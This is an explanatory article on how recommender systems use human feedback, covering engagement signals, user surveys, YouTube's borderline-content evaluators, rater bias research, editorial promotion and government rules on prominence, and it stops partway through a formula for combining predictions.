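# Human Feedback in Recommender Systems: Who Rates, What Gets Promoted, and Whether It Changes What People Watch

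## What counts as human feedback, and how does it reach the ranking?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person, usually by predicting how that person will respond to each one. Recommender systems fill the home pages of YouTube and Netflix, the feeds of Facebook, TikTok and X, and the product suggestions in online shops. They exist because there are far more items than anyone has time to look through. According to Meta, which owns Facebook, most Facebook users have more posts waiting than they could browse in one session.

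The predictions are based on human feedback, which is anything people do or say that a recommender system can learn from. Some feedback is deliberate, such as a star rating, a survey answer or a label from a paid rater. Most is a by-product of use, such as a click, a pause or forty seconds of watching.

### From ratings to clicks, and back to questions

The early systems asked people to rate items. This kind of feedback is explicit, because people know they are giving a judgement. GroupLens, which researchers at MIT and the University of Minnesota described in 1994, collected scores from one to five for messages on Usenet, a network of discussion groups. It predicted a reader's score for an unread message from the scores of readers who had agreed with that reader before, a method known as collaborative filtering. The Minnesota group later opened MovieLens, a site where people rate films.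 In 2006 Netflix offered the million-dollar Netflix Prize to the first team that could predict its customers' star ratings 10% more accurately than its own software, and a team won it in 2009.

Rating takes effort, though, and most people rarely do it. Platforms can record behaviour, or implicit feedback, on every visit. During the 2010s the large platforms turned to ranking by predicted engagement, meaning what a user does with an item, such as clicking, liking, sharing, commenting or watching. Instagram and Twitter made the change in 2016. The commercial reason was retention, meaning whether users keep coming back. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) reports that in platforms' experiments, people with engagement-ranked feeds return substantially more over the long run than people with chronological ones.

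The behaviour a platform predicts still affects what it promotes. Google's *Scoring*, a lesson in its course for developers, warns that a system tends to promote clickbait if it maximises only clicks, and overly long videos if it maximises only watch time. In 2012, YouTube moved from maximising clicks to maximising a mix of clicks and watch time.

Platforms have since gone back to asking users directly. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest public account of current practice. It reports on a workshop of 18 people, including staff from seven large platforms. Much of it rests on participants' accounts of unpublished work, so outsiders cannot check all of it. Five of the seven platforms were already using surveys about individual items. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User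 Feedback* (2026) describes how Facebook asks randomly chosen viewers of its short videos to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the video they have just seen matches their interests. Facebook collects thousands of answers a day. Its older rules of thumb inferred interest from behaviour, and viewers agreed only 48.3% of the time when those rules marked a video as a match. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes another short-video platform that uses questionnaire answers in its ranking.

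### One request for a feed

When someone opens an app, the system has a fraction of a second to choose a few dozen items from an enormous catalog. Google's *Recommendation systems overview* divides the common design into candidate generation, scoring, and re-ranking. On YouTube, candidate generation cuts billions of videos to hundreds or thousands, so a slower, more accurate model has to score only those.

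X, formerly Twitter, has disclosed more of its recommender system than its rivals have. According to the documentation published with its code (X, 2026), the system starts building a "For You" feed by retrieving the viewer's recent activity and the list of accounts they follow. It collects recent posts from those accounts. To find posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow, it uses one neural network to turn the viewer's history into a list of numbers and another to turn every post into a list of the same length. It multiplies the two lists term by term, adds up the products, and keeps the posts with the highest totals. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the viewer has already seen, and posts from accounts or with keywords the viewer has muted.

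Next, a model estimates the probability that the viewer will like each remaining post, reply to it, share it, report it, block its author, and so on. The system combines these estimates into a ranking score and orders the posts by it. Final rules then adjust the order. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code that X released in August 2026, reports that a few thousand candidates go in, 50 survive scoring, and 35 reach the screen. The other 15 are there to replace posts that later safety checks remove. An author's second post in the same batch keeps 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%, which stops one account from filling the page. Posts by accounts the viewer does not follow keep 75%.

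Facebook's short-video feed works similarly. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system* describes a lightweight model that picks roughly 10 to 100 videos, and heavier models that then predict, for example, how long the viewer will watch each one and whether they will ask to see fewer like it. In the last stage, a platform can also add aims that have little to do with the viewer's response. *E2E-GRec* (2025), a paper on training recommenders, lists diversity, fairness and monetisation.

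A like affects the ranking indirectly. The model trains on it to learn what similar people like, and the system also adds it to the user's history, which it uses to predict that user's next response.

### The ranking score

In its simplest form the score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × prediction₁ + w₂ × prediction₂ + …

X added its working weights to the public code on 13 August 2026, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"; Antipov, 2026). In that release a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, a copied link 20 and a report −234, so the ratio in the title is correct. Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that a viewer will take that action, not the number of likes or reports the post has already received. If a viewer has a 10% chance of liking a post, a 1% chance of replying and a 0.01% chance of reporting it, the like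 and the reply each add 0.05 to the score, and the report subtracts 0.023. Rare actions need large weights to have a noticeable effect on the score, so the popular inference that one report cancels 468 likes is wrong, as *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out.

Any figure for these weights needs a date because they change often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted when Twitter first released its formula in 2023. According to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread about the newest code by a user called Mick, the weight on a like had risen to 0.708 by December 2026, and the weight on "not interested" had gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72.

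What a weight does is easiest to see with two videos and two predictions. The system expects a viewer to watch video A for 4 minutes and gives a 0.3 probability that they will call it satisfying. For video B it expects 3 minutes and a probability of 0.8. Let the score be minutes plus *w* times satisfaction:

A = 4 + 0.3*w*

B = 3 + 0.8*w*

With *w* = 1, A leads by 4.3 to 3.8. With *w* = 4, B leads by 6.2 to 5.2. The two tie when 0.5*w* = 1, so A leads until *w* reaches 2. The weight is the number of minutes of watching the platform would give up to turn a certainly unsatisfied viewer into a certainly satisfied one, so at *w* = 2 it would give up two minutes. Even if both predictions were perfect, the order would still depend on *w*, so choosing the weight is a value judgement.

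Which *w* keeps the most people coming back is a factual question, but a hard one to answer. Platforms often want to find the weights that maximise long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues found no consensus on how to do it. Experiments have to be large and long, so a platform can try only a few of the possible combinations, and real formulas often contain hundreds of extra terms. Using records of past use takes fewer resources and gives more precise estimates, but these mix the effect of the weights with unseen differences between users. Even if a platform found the retention-maximising weights, choosing them would still depend on a judgement that the feed should maximise retention.

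### Six kinds of signal

Cunningham and colleagues sort what platforms measure into six classes. The table uses their definitions and adds how each signal usually affects the feed.

| Signal | Who gives it | How plentiful | Personal to the viewer? | Usual route into the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement: clicks, likes, comments, watch time | Users, in the course of use | Very, though a small share of users and items often accounts for most of it | Yes | Trains the predictions in the score |
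| Quality score: a score for an item regardless of who views it | Paid raters, a classifier trained on their labels, or fixed rules | Few human labels, but a classifier can cover every item | No | A term in the score, or a demotion |
| Item survey: a question about one specific item | Users whom the platform asks, typically at random | Sparse | Yes | Trains a survey model, which predicts the answers nobody gave |
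| Whole-experience survey: a question about the platform or the person's life in general | Users whom the platform asks | Sparse | Yes, but tied to no item | Helps staff judge a change to the ranking |
| User control: "not interested", mute, block, topic settings | Users who go looking for the button | Sparse: a few per cent of users at most, leaving aside follows | Yes | Changes the feed directly, and can train predictions |
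| Retention: daily or monthly active users, number of sessions | Every user, by returning or staying away | One record per user per period | Yes, but tied to no item | Helps staff judge changes and choose weights |

Cunningham and colleagues class a like as engagement rather than a control, because a control directly changes what the user sees, while a like is a social act visible to others. Similar wording can appear in both controls and surveys. "Show more" on a Facebook post is a control that, according to Meta, temporarily raises the ranking score of that post and posts like it. Facebook has also asked people "more or less like this?" as a survey question. If a platform averages the survey answers about an item across everyone who responded, the result is a quality score for that item.

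Plentiful signals tend to be hard to interpret. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, someone who likes a picture of a singer at the Grammys may like the singer, the awards or the dress. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Taxonomy of User Signals* (2025) places signals on four scales: from impulsive to deliberate, from effortless to onerous, from inferred to stated preference, and from ambiguous to clear. Resharing a link without opening it is impulsive and takes little effort. A long comment takes thought and effort but remains ambiguous, since people also write long comments on things they detest. Survey answers and user controls are at the clear end of the last scale, though this slightly overstates the clarity of surveys, because answers shift with the wording of the question.

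Another advantage of surveys is that the platform chooses whom to ask. Engagement data and user controls over-represent the people who click and complain most, and organised groups can manipulate both. How well a random sample corrects these problems depends on who replies.

### What it means to optimise something

Critics often say that platforms optimise for engagement, and platforms reply that they optimise for something better. Both can be right, because a company can pursue a measure at any of the four levels that Cunningham and colleagues distinguish.

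Company goals, such as daily active users, revenue or the share of views that go to rule-breaking posts, are at the top. Team goals come next. They typically run for 6 to 12 months, and a team measures its progress by comparing users who received its changes with a group who did not. The third level consists of the measures, prominently clicks and views, that teams use to decide whether to launch a single change, usually after a test of one or two weeks. The predictions and weights inside the ranking score are at the bottom. The lower levels are supposed to serve the higher ones, but they can conflict. When YouTube added watch time to its objective in 2012, clicks fell in the short term and retention rose in the long term, so a team that judged launches by clicks would have rejected the change.

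Outsiders therefore can't infer much about what the company wants from a measure's place in the formula. For example, the predicted answer to Facebook's interest survey enters the formula at the bottom level, but Meta also counts retention, a top-level goal, as a measure of success. It says retention improved but gives no figure. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and total engagement by 5.2%. If satisfaction had risen and retention had fallen, Meta would have had to choose between them, and an outsider couldn't tell which it would have chosen from the survey's presence in the formula.

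### A/B tests and holdout experiments

Both the launch decision and the longer team goal depend on randomised experiments. In an A/B test, the platform randomly assigns users to two groups, changes the ranking for one, and compares the two. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so if they differ by more than chance would produce, the platform can attribute the difference to the new ranking. Comparing this month with last month would not isolate the ranking's effect, because holidays, elections and rival apps also affect what people watch.

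A holdout experiment uses the same logic over a longer period. The platform launches a change, or a year's worth of changes, but leaves a random group of users on the old version, often for months, because people adjust slowly. When Facebook gave some users a semi-chronological feed, their time on the platform was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the test ended, so the test showed the direction of the effect but not its final size. Twitter kept a group on a chronological feed from 2016, and a 2022 paper found that those users saw about 38% fewer posts a day than others.

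Cunningham and colleagues warn that these comparisons measure only effects on viewers. If a new ranking rule leads creators to make angrier or longer videos, those videos reach both groups, so comparing the groups will miss most of the effect.

Sample size is the other constraint, and it limits surveys more than clicks. Even large changes to ranking have typically moved broad attitudes such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations. By the usual formula, a test with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real effect needs about 6,300 answers in each group to detect a shift of 0.05, and about 157,000 to detect a shift of 0.01. A large platform collects that many clicks within minutes but may not collect that many survey answers during a two-week test. An internal Facebook document from 2020 called measures of user sentiment "often too noisy to give guidance in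 everyday product decisions". A platform can sincerely want satisfied users and still decide most of its launches on behaviour, because its tests often can't detect changes in satisfaction.

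## Who decides what counts as good content?

Platforms learn about content from the people who view it, but they also appoint curators to judge it. A curator here is a person or body whose judgement of content affects what other people see. Some curators are contractors who rate videos at home for an hourly wage. Others are doctors who advise on medical claims, editors who fill a playlist, or managers who write the contractors' instructions. Their judgements usually enter the ranking as a quality score.

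### How YouTube labels a video

YouTube has described its system in more detail than most. In January 2019 it announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules without doing so. Its examples were videos that promote a phony cure for a serious illness, claim the earth is flat, or make blatantly false claims about 9/11. It expected the change to affect less than 1% of the content on the site. The videos stayed available and could still appear in search results and in recommendations to a channel's subscribers. The policy began in the United States, and by March 2021 YouTube had extended it to every country where it operates.

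The process starts with evaluators who watch a video and answer questions about it. YouTube explained in 2021 that evaluators judging whether a video is "authoritative" consider whether it delivers on its promise, what expertise that would take, and the reputation of the speaker and the channel. They also note its main topic and whether it is satire. Those judging whether a video is borderline consider whether it is inaccurate, misleading, deceptive, insensitive or intolerant, and whether it could cause harm. These criteria call for different kinds of judgement. Medical training helps an evaluator judge whether orange juice cures cancer, one of YouTube's own examples, but not whether a joke is intolerant.

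According to YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* (December 2019), evaluators give up to nine opinions on a video, and doctors advise on videos about specific treatments. YouTube combines the answers about borderline content into a score for how likely the video is to be borderline or to contain harmful misinformation. Using several evaluators removes a lot of individual error. If each is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of nine is right about 90% of the time. That calculation fails when evaluators share a blind spot or follow the same bad instruction, because they then make the same mistakes.

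Evaluators can watch only a small fraction of the videos people upload, so YouTube uses their answers to train classifiers, which are models that learn which features go with which label. The classifiers then label videos that no evaluator has seen, reproducing the evaluators' mistakes as well as their good judgement. By the end of 2019, these models were reviewing hundreds of thousands of hours of video a day.

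The labels then affect the ranking in two ways. For news and information, a higher authoritativeness score means more promotion. A borderline label means demotion, whatever the topic. Suppose the ranking score is expected minutes of watching plus twice the predicted probability that the viewer will be satisfied. For a particular viewer, the system predicts 6 minutes and a probability of 0.9 for a flat-earth video, and 4 minutes and 0.7 for a documentary about the planets:

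flat-earth video = 6 + 2 × 0.9 = 7.8

documentary = 4 + 2 × 0.7 = 5.4

If a borderline label halves the score, the flat-earth video drops to 3.9 and loses. Even if the system were certain that this viewer would be satisfied, the score would rise only to 4. YouTube accepts that someone may report being very satisfied with flat-earth videos, but still does not want to recommend them. It says that clicks, watch time, likes and survey answers "can be overruled" by its responsibility to users and society.

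YouTube still employs evaluators, but its public account of what they do has become vaguer. In January 2022 YouTube published the criteria for both labels on its main page about recommendations, *Recommendations*, and said that it did not proactively recommend borderline videos except to a channel's subscribers. By June 2026 both labels had gone from that page. YouTube now says there that external evaluators help it understand how "an average viewer might perceive the content". It still takes a channel's reputation and quality into account, and still promotes what it calls high-quality voices on news, personal finance, medicine and science. In a help page, *External evaluators and recommendations*, YouTube confirms that evaluators' feedback helps train its systems. An average viewer's perception is a different standard from a specialist's, since an average viewer may find a false medical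 video convincing, but YouTube may well be demoting the same videos as before.

### Raters at Google Search and Facebook

Google owns YouTube, and YouTube's evaluators train on the same public guidelines as the people who rate results for Google Search. Google says it uses the search ratings differently, to test changes that engineers propose to the ranking. Sullivan (2020), in *How insights from people around the world make Google Search better*, put the number of search raters at more than 10,000. For each proposal, Google samples perhaps a few hundred queries and shows raters two sets of results for each query, one from the current system and one from the proposed one. Raters judge how well each page meets the need behind the query and research the reputation of its source. For a carrot cake recipe, that might mean checking whether the author has cooking credentials. In 2019, Google ran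 383,605 search quality tests and 62,937 side-by-side comparisons, and made more than 3,600 changes to Search.

On this account, raters help Google decide which ranking system to launch, but their ratings don't directly affect where the rated pages appear. Google still held this position in May 2026, when its search advocate John Mueller wrote in a post that the rater guidelines are not a guide for search ranking. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026) reproduces the post.

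Hobo, a search-marketing blog, reports that the judge's remedies opinion in the US government's antitrust case against Google describes two of Google's ranking models, RankEmbed and RankEmbedBERT, as trained on search logs and on scores from human raters. This contradicts Google's public line, as Hobo says, but only in part. A model can learn what raters tend to like from their ratings of some pages and apply that to billions of others, without any page's own rating counting towards its position. Sullivan's narrow statement could therefore be true, but the impression that raters merely measure the system's performance would be wrong. If Hobo describes the opinion accurately, Search and YouTube use their raters in much the same way.

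Google still runs the search programme. It expanded the guidelines to 182 pages in September 2025 and added examples for rating the AI-written summaries that now appear above many results, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gains AI Overview & YMYL Definitions* (2025). "YMYL" stands for "your money or your life", Google's name for topics where bad information could harm someone's health, finances or safety.

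Facebook has disclosed much less. Cunningham and colleagues say its quality signals include scores from professional raters, who judge how far an item informs, connects or entertains. Facebook also had a secret internal ranking of news publishers called "news ecosystem quality", according to Gizmodo's summary of a New York Times investigation. Days after the US election of November 2020, Mark Zuckerberg agreed to give this ranking more weight in the feed, though Facebook did not plan to make the change permanent. The extra weight reflected an executive's decision, which could be reversed, rather than an improvement in the publishers' journalism.

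Facebook also paid outside fact-checking organisations and demoted posts based on their verdicts. Meta ended that programme in the United States in 2025 and replaced it with notes that volunteers write and rate. It is unclear whether professional raters' scores still affect the Facebook feed.

### Who the raters are

When YouTube announced its borderline policy, Gizmodo repeatedly asked who the evaluators were and which organisations they belonged to. A spokesperson would say only that they were external and were "everyday people across the US". Raters have given some details of the work themselves. Zyppy's *I Secretly Worked As A Google Search Quality Rater* describes part-time contract work in the United States at around $15 an hour with almost no benefits, open to people with a high-school education who pass a series of tests. In 2017, raters interviewed for BuzzFeed News' *YouTube Has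 A Massive Child Exploitation Problem* said that contractors paid $10 to $17 an hour. One contractor capped the work at 26 hours a week.

People who take such jobs are unlikely to be a cross-section of the public. Google tries to address this in its *General Guidelines* (2025) with a section headed "Raters Must Represent People in their Rating Locale", which means that raters should judge as people in their area would. But raters can guess wrong, and they are probably worst at guessing the views of people in their area whom they never meet.

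Most of the measured evidence on how much the choice of rater matters comes from studies of similar tasks outside the platforms. Even experts often disagree. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (2021), Jennifer Allen and colleagues had three professional fact-checkers research 207 news stories that Facebook had flagged for checking. The fact-checkers' accuracy ratings had an average correlation of 0.62, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and all three put a story in the same category only about half the time. They were trained and had time to investigate, so contractors with a minute per video would be unlikely to agree more often.

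Some disagreement follows political lines. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Maarten Sap and colleagues (2022) asked Americans about their beliefs and had them rate how toxic posts were. Raters who were more conservative or scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. A company that hired raters mostly from one end of the political spectrum would get a different classifier from one that hired mostly from the other, even with identical instructions.

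Raters' judgments also vary by nationality, even within one language. For *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2024), Nayeon Lee and colleagues gave 1,580 English posts to raters in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States. The majority verdicts of all five countries matched on only 56.2% of the posts, and the two countries furthest apart disagreed on 26%. YouTube's system for borderline content at first used evaluators only from the United States. By the end of 2019 YouTube was using evaluators around the world and had extended the policy to Britain, Ireland and South Africa, among other countries. Using evaluators from more countries was a sensible precaution, because a classifier trained on one country's labels would apply that country's standard of intolerance to everyone else. But people probably disagree more about hate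 speech than about medical falsehoods, so the study's figures can't be taken as error rates for YouTube's labels as a whole.

### What the guidelines ask for

Managers who write rating guidelines have more influence than any single rater, because every rater follows the guidelines. The clearest public example of guidelines going wrong comes from the BuzzFeed News investigation, during an outcry over disturbing videos aimed at children. The reporters obtained 64 pages of instructions for YouTube's search raters, dated April 2017. Raters had to score a video's quality by the effort or skill that went into it, so editing, sound mixing and original animation all counted in its favour. One example in the instructions was a video that combined a moaning noise with jarring music and disturbing images. YouTube told raters to give it the highest quality rating, because its author had animated it with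 care and had built a brand around such material.

One rater said that they could flag a violent video but still had to call it high quality if the task asked for quality. Another said that a minute per video was generous, although some videos ran for hours, and raters reported that their employer could penalise them for working slowly. One admitted to entering ratings at random without watching. Using more raters per video would reduce the effect of random ratings, but it would not help if nine conscientious raters all followed the instruction to reward production values.

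YouTube told BuzzFeed News that these raters did not determine where videos ranked in search results. But according to the guidelines, one purpose of the quality ratings was to help decide which video to watch next. The investigation predates the borderline policy, and YouTube's evaluators now use different guidelines, so it is better evidence of how such a programme can fail than of how YouTube's works today.

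Managers can also change a threshold without changing any definition. In December 2024, YouTube quietly raised the limit on prohibited material in public-interest videos from a quarter of the video to half, according to Boston University's *YouTube Is the Latest Media Platform to Loosen Content Moderation*. That limit determines when a video must be removed, but a platform can change a demotion threshold in the same way. A reviewer could describe a video exactly as before, and the outcome would be different.

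### Who picks the survey question

Even when platforms use surveys to let users judge content, someone at the company chooses the questions. According to Cunningham, who worked as a data scientist at Facebook and Twitter, platforms often test several wordings and choose one by comparing the answers with their own internal measures. These measures cover quality and "sensitive" content, such as abuse and hyper-partisan politics. Cunningham thinks this explains why some of the questions are so awkward, such as Facebook's "is this good for the world?"

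Cunningham and colleagues later made the claim more specific, writing that former Facebook employees have said the company chose "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. Their source is Cunningham's own earlier note, so the public evidence is thinner than the plural "employees" suggests. The claim is still plausible. An internal Facebook document from 2020 described the question as meant to support models that would demote posts to reduce negative experiences. Staff from several other platforms also told the workshop that they had looked for wordings that matched their existing quality measures.

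A company might do this because users' opinions are easier to defend than its own. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can look for an innocuous question to justify a more controversial intervention. According to Cunningham, managers told engineers on Facebook's News Feed in 2020 to avoid words such as "trust", "quality" and "authority" and to talk only about what users preferred. If a post scores badly on "good for the world", Facebook can demote it and truthfully say that it followed its users' answers.

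Still, Facebook found that users rated the 1–2% of posts with the widest reach "bad for the world" more often, and "good for the world" less often, than the average post. Lindsay, a former Facebook employee, argues from this result in *Facebook Has a Recipe For Better Social Media* that the company should train its ranking on such surveys. But the way the survey question was chosen limits what the answers can show. In Cunningham's experience, posts with more engagement score higher on most survey questions, and people often rate misinformation as "informative" and "worth my time". If a company tests ten questions and keeps the one whose answers match its raters' scores, that match is not independent evidence that users agree with the raters.

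### Promotion by hand

Raters, guidelines and surveys affect individual items indirectly, but some employees can choose an item and promote it themselves. In January 2023 Forbes reported that staff at TikTok and its parent company, ByteDance, could "heat" a video by setting a target number of views, and the system would put the video into people's feeds until it reached that target. An internal document put heated videos at 1–2% of all daily views. Staff had used the tool to court influencers and businesses, and some had misused it to promote their own accounts or those of people close to them. TikTok replied that only a few people could approve promotions in the United States, and that promoted videos made up about 0.002% of the videos in feeds there. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of views and the second is a share of videos, and a few videos can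 collect many views. Heated videos had no label telling viewers that staff had chosen them.

Facebook's editors caused a bigger political dispute. Contractors with backgrounds in journalism chose the topics for its Trending Topics box, a list of popular news stories, and wrote the headlines. In May 2016 Gizmodo published a former contractor's allegation that colleagues had routinely kept out stories popular with conservatives. Facebook investigated and said that the team had approved conservative and liberal topics at virtually identical rates, though it could not rule out isolated improper actions. Equal approval rates don't show that the team was unbiased, because the topics it considered could have differed in merit. In August 2016 Facebook dismissed the contractors and let software choose most of the list. Within days, the list was promoting a false story that Fox News had fired the presenter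 Megyn Kelly.

Cunningham writes that Facebook responded to the criticism by shutting down many projects that involved human judgement and replacing them with automatic systems. This removed the people whom critics could accuse of bias, but somebody still had to decide what the software would count as a trend.

The economists Luis Aguiar and Joel Waldfogel (2018) measured the power of music editors in *Platforms, Promotion, and Product Discovery* by studying what happened to songs when Spotify added them to its playlists. A place on Today's Top Hits, which then had 18.5 million followers, brought a song almost 20 million more streams, worth between $116,000 and $163,000 in payments from Spotify.

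In later work with Sarah Waldfogel, they tested whether the editors were biased. Spotify's editors rank the new songs on the New Music Friday playlists, and the ranking reflects how promising they think each song is. If songs by women later did better than songs by men that the editors had ranked equally, the editors must have been underrating women. Using data from 2017, the researchers found that the rankings favoured music from independent labels, and found some evidence that they favoured music by women. Both findings run counter to the usual complaints about the industry. However, the test defines merit as later streams, so it would count an editor as biased for deliberately giving a high rank to good music with a small audience, which some listeners would consider part of doing the job well.

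*The Editor and the Algorithm*, by Christian Peukert, Ananya Sen and Jörg Claussen, reports a field experiment comparing a human editor with a personalised algorithm on the home page of a large German news site. Some readers saw the article the editor had chosen for a slot, and others saw one the algorithm had chosen. On average the algorithm won more clicks, but the editor did relatively better when the site had little data about a reader and when readers' preferences varied more. The researchers calculated that the best combination of editor and algorithm could raise clicks by up to 13%. Editors evidently know something that the click data do not contain. Because the experiment counted clicks, it cannot show whether the editor's choices left readers better informed, which is the main reason a newspaper would give for having an editor.

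### Governments as curators

States can also tell platforms what content to favour. China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since 1 March 2022, require providers to uphold "mainstream values" and to display content that conforms to them in prominent places, including an app's first screen, lists of hot searches and pop-up windows. Services that could influence public opinion must register their algorithms with the authorities. Providers must also let users switch off personalised recommendations and delete the labels used to profile them.

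The UK is considering a narrower power. Ofcom's *Public service content should be findable on YouTube* (2025) recommended making programmes from public service broadcasters such as the BBC easy to find on other companies' platforms. Ministers took up the idea for news in June 2026, when the UK government's consultation paper *Watch this space* (2026) proposed exploring laws that would require social media, and possibly video platforms, to make trustworthy news prominent. It cited the summer 2024 riots that followed the Southport stabbings, when, according to Ofcom, algorithmic recommendations helped spread misleading and divisive accounts.

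The government has not yet decided who counts as trustworthy. Its suggested starting point is the existing legal definition of a recognised news publisher, which covers broadcasters as well as UK-based publishers with editorial control, a standards code and a complaints procedure. This definition applies to organisations rather than stories, so a mistaken report by a qualifying newspaper would get help, while an accurate one by an independent creator might not. The big advantage of judging organisations is that officials would not have to rule on individual stories. The government has also promised open criteria and a plurality of views, but it would still set the test for news outlets whose job includes criticising it.

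Sood (2026) reports in *This proposal has YouTube worried about its recommendation algorithm* that YouTube objects to the plan because it could force the platform to recommend certain news channels over creators' videos, reducing creators' reach and making recommendations less personal. YouTube already favours some news sources by choice. In 2019 it said that, for searches such as "Brexit", an average of 93% of the videos in the top ten results worldwide came from channels it rated as high-authority, and it named CNN, Fox News and the Guardian among the sources it favoured. Part of the dispute is therefore about whether YouTube or Parliament should choose which sources to favour.

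### When to overrule a satisfied viewer

The case for expert judgement is strong where viewers can't check quality for themselves. Viewers who can judge whether a joke is funny can't tell from a video whether a cancer treatment works. Cunningham compares ranking by engagement to selling apples by looks alone, which would fill the shops with beautiful, tasteless apples. Satisfaction surveys only partly fix this, because a viewer who believes a false claim may be pleased to have learned it. False claims can also harm people who never saw the video, such as a child whose parents decide against vaccination.

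Leaving quality out of the ranking would not make a platform neutral. Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta and helped write the workshop paper on ranking signals, argues in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024) that "not making a choice is still a choice". Publishers told Meta that its ranking gave them reasons to publish things they were not proud of.

The objection is that curators exercise this power over contested questions, and that the people affected can't easily hold them to account. Experts can also be wrong, or more certain than the evidence allows. In February 2021, after consulting health bodies, Facebook began removing posts claiming that the virus behind COVID-19 was man-made. It stopped in May, as scientists and governments began to take the possibility of a laboratory accident more seriously. A viewer who was satisfied with one of those posts was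 not obviously misinformed. YouTube gives a similar reason for leaving borderline videos on the site, saying that there is often no clear consensus on what counts as misinformation and that judgments can vary with a person's perspective and background. That is a good argument against removing the videos, but it also counts against demoting them with much confidence.

YouTube has a good case for overruling viewers on false claims about medical treatments, where qualified people largely agree and a mistake can harm someone's health, but a weak one on "insensitive or intolerant" content, where raters have been found to disagree along lines of politics and nationality. YouTube combines both criteria into a single borderline score, so a creator whose video drops out of recommendations can't tell whether a doctor found a factual error or a few contractors disliked the tone. If YouTube published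 a separate score for each criterion, along with how often evaluators agreed on it, outsiders could see which kind of judgement had affected a video's recommendations.

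## How do a few survey answers come to rank every item?

A platform can ask about only a tiny share of what people watch. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* reports that Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, shows a questionnaire on about 0.5% of video views, and that viewers tap fewer than 2% of those questionnaires. That is less than one answer per 10,000 views. When the system considers recommending a video, it is quite possible that nobody has answered a question about it.

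Platforms train a survey model on the answers they receive, and use it to predict how any user would answer about any item. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this is no different in principle from predicting whether someone will click. In practice, though, there is much less data to learn from. YouTube said in 2021 that its recommender learned from more than 80 billion signals a day, whereas Facebook's survey about short videos brings in thousands of answers a day.

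Building a survey model takes five steps. The platform chooses a view, asks the viewer about it, turns the answer into a label, trains a model on the labels, and feeds the model's predictions into the ranking. Companies make different choices at each step, and those choices affect what the system promotes.

### Asking and labelling

Platforms usually choose at random which views to follow with a survey, but they differ in which views qualify. *Retentive Relevance*, a paper by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta for the 2026 ICWSM conference on social media, describes surveys that could appear after any recommended video, even one the viewer had skipped. Kuaishou surveys people only after they have watched a video for 7 seconds or reached its halfway point. Its answers therefore come from people who have seen enough to judge, but they don't cover videos that people reject at once, so the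 model has to learn about those from viewers' behaviour.

The questions also differ. Facebook asks, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Kuaishou asks whether the viewer is satisfied and offers "uncertain" as a third answer, so that people without an opinion don't have to invent one. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes two surveys that TikTok runs. One asks whether people liked a video they recently watched. The other asks whether a video is suitable for TikTok, and anyone who answers "no" or "only for 18+" gets a second page asking why. The listed reasons include sexual, hateful, violent, spammy and uninteresting content.

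A model is trained to predict a number, so the platform converts each answer into a label, usually 1 or 0. Platforms differ in how they label lukewarm answers. Bakhshi and colleagues count the top two points of their five-point scale as 1 and the bottom two as 0. They discard the middle answers, because including them made the model 2.3% worse at telling the two groups apart. TikTok's satisfaction label is 1 for "I don't like it" and 0 for everything else, so a neutral answer counts the same as an enthusiastic one. YouTube counts only four and five stars as a success, which puts a three-star video with the failures. A dull but harmless video would therefore do much better in a feed built to avoid videos people dislike, using TikTok's label, than in one built to find videos people rate highly, using YouTube's.

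### Valued watch time

YouTube's measure, "valued watch time", is the time people spend on videos they consider valuable. YouTube asks viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and the time counts only if they give it four or five. A ten-minute video rated three stars adds nothing, while a four-minute video rated five stars adds four minutes. This corrects a weakness of plain watch time, which counts in full even the videos a viewer regrets watching.

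Few people answer the surveys, so YouTube trains a model to predict the ratings everyone else would have given. It checks the predictions against answers it kept out of the training data, because a model can score well on the answers it was trained on by memorising them.

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google built this kind of prediction into a ranking model that it tested on YouTube. For each candidate video, the model predicted several responses. Some concerned engagement, such as clicks and watch time, and others concerned satisfaction, such as likes, dismissals and ratings, which according to Cunningham and colleagues included survey answers. For yes-or-no responses, training penalised the model more heavily when it had given a lower probability to what the viewer did. For ratings, the penalty was the squared error, so if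 the viewer gave 5, predicting 4 led to a penalty of 1 and predicting 2 led to a penalty of 9.

Using one network to predict every response makes rare responses, such as ratings, easier to predict, because the network can learn about videos and viewers from plentiful clicks and reuse that knowledge. But if the features that attract clicks have little to do with those that earn good ratings, clicks can dominate what the network learns and make its rating predictions worse. To address this, Google divided part of the network into "experts", small sub-networks that each specialise in different aspects of the input. Each prediction had its own gate, which set how much it drew on each expert.

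The model then combined the predictions by weighted multiplication, with weights that engineers tuned by hand. In the usual form of this method, each weight is an exponent:

score = prediction₁^w₁ × prediction₂^w₂ × …

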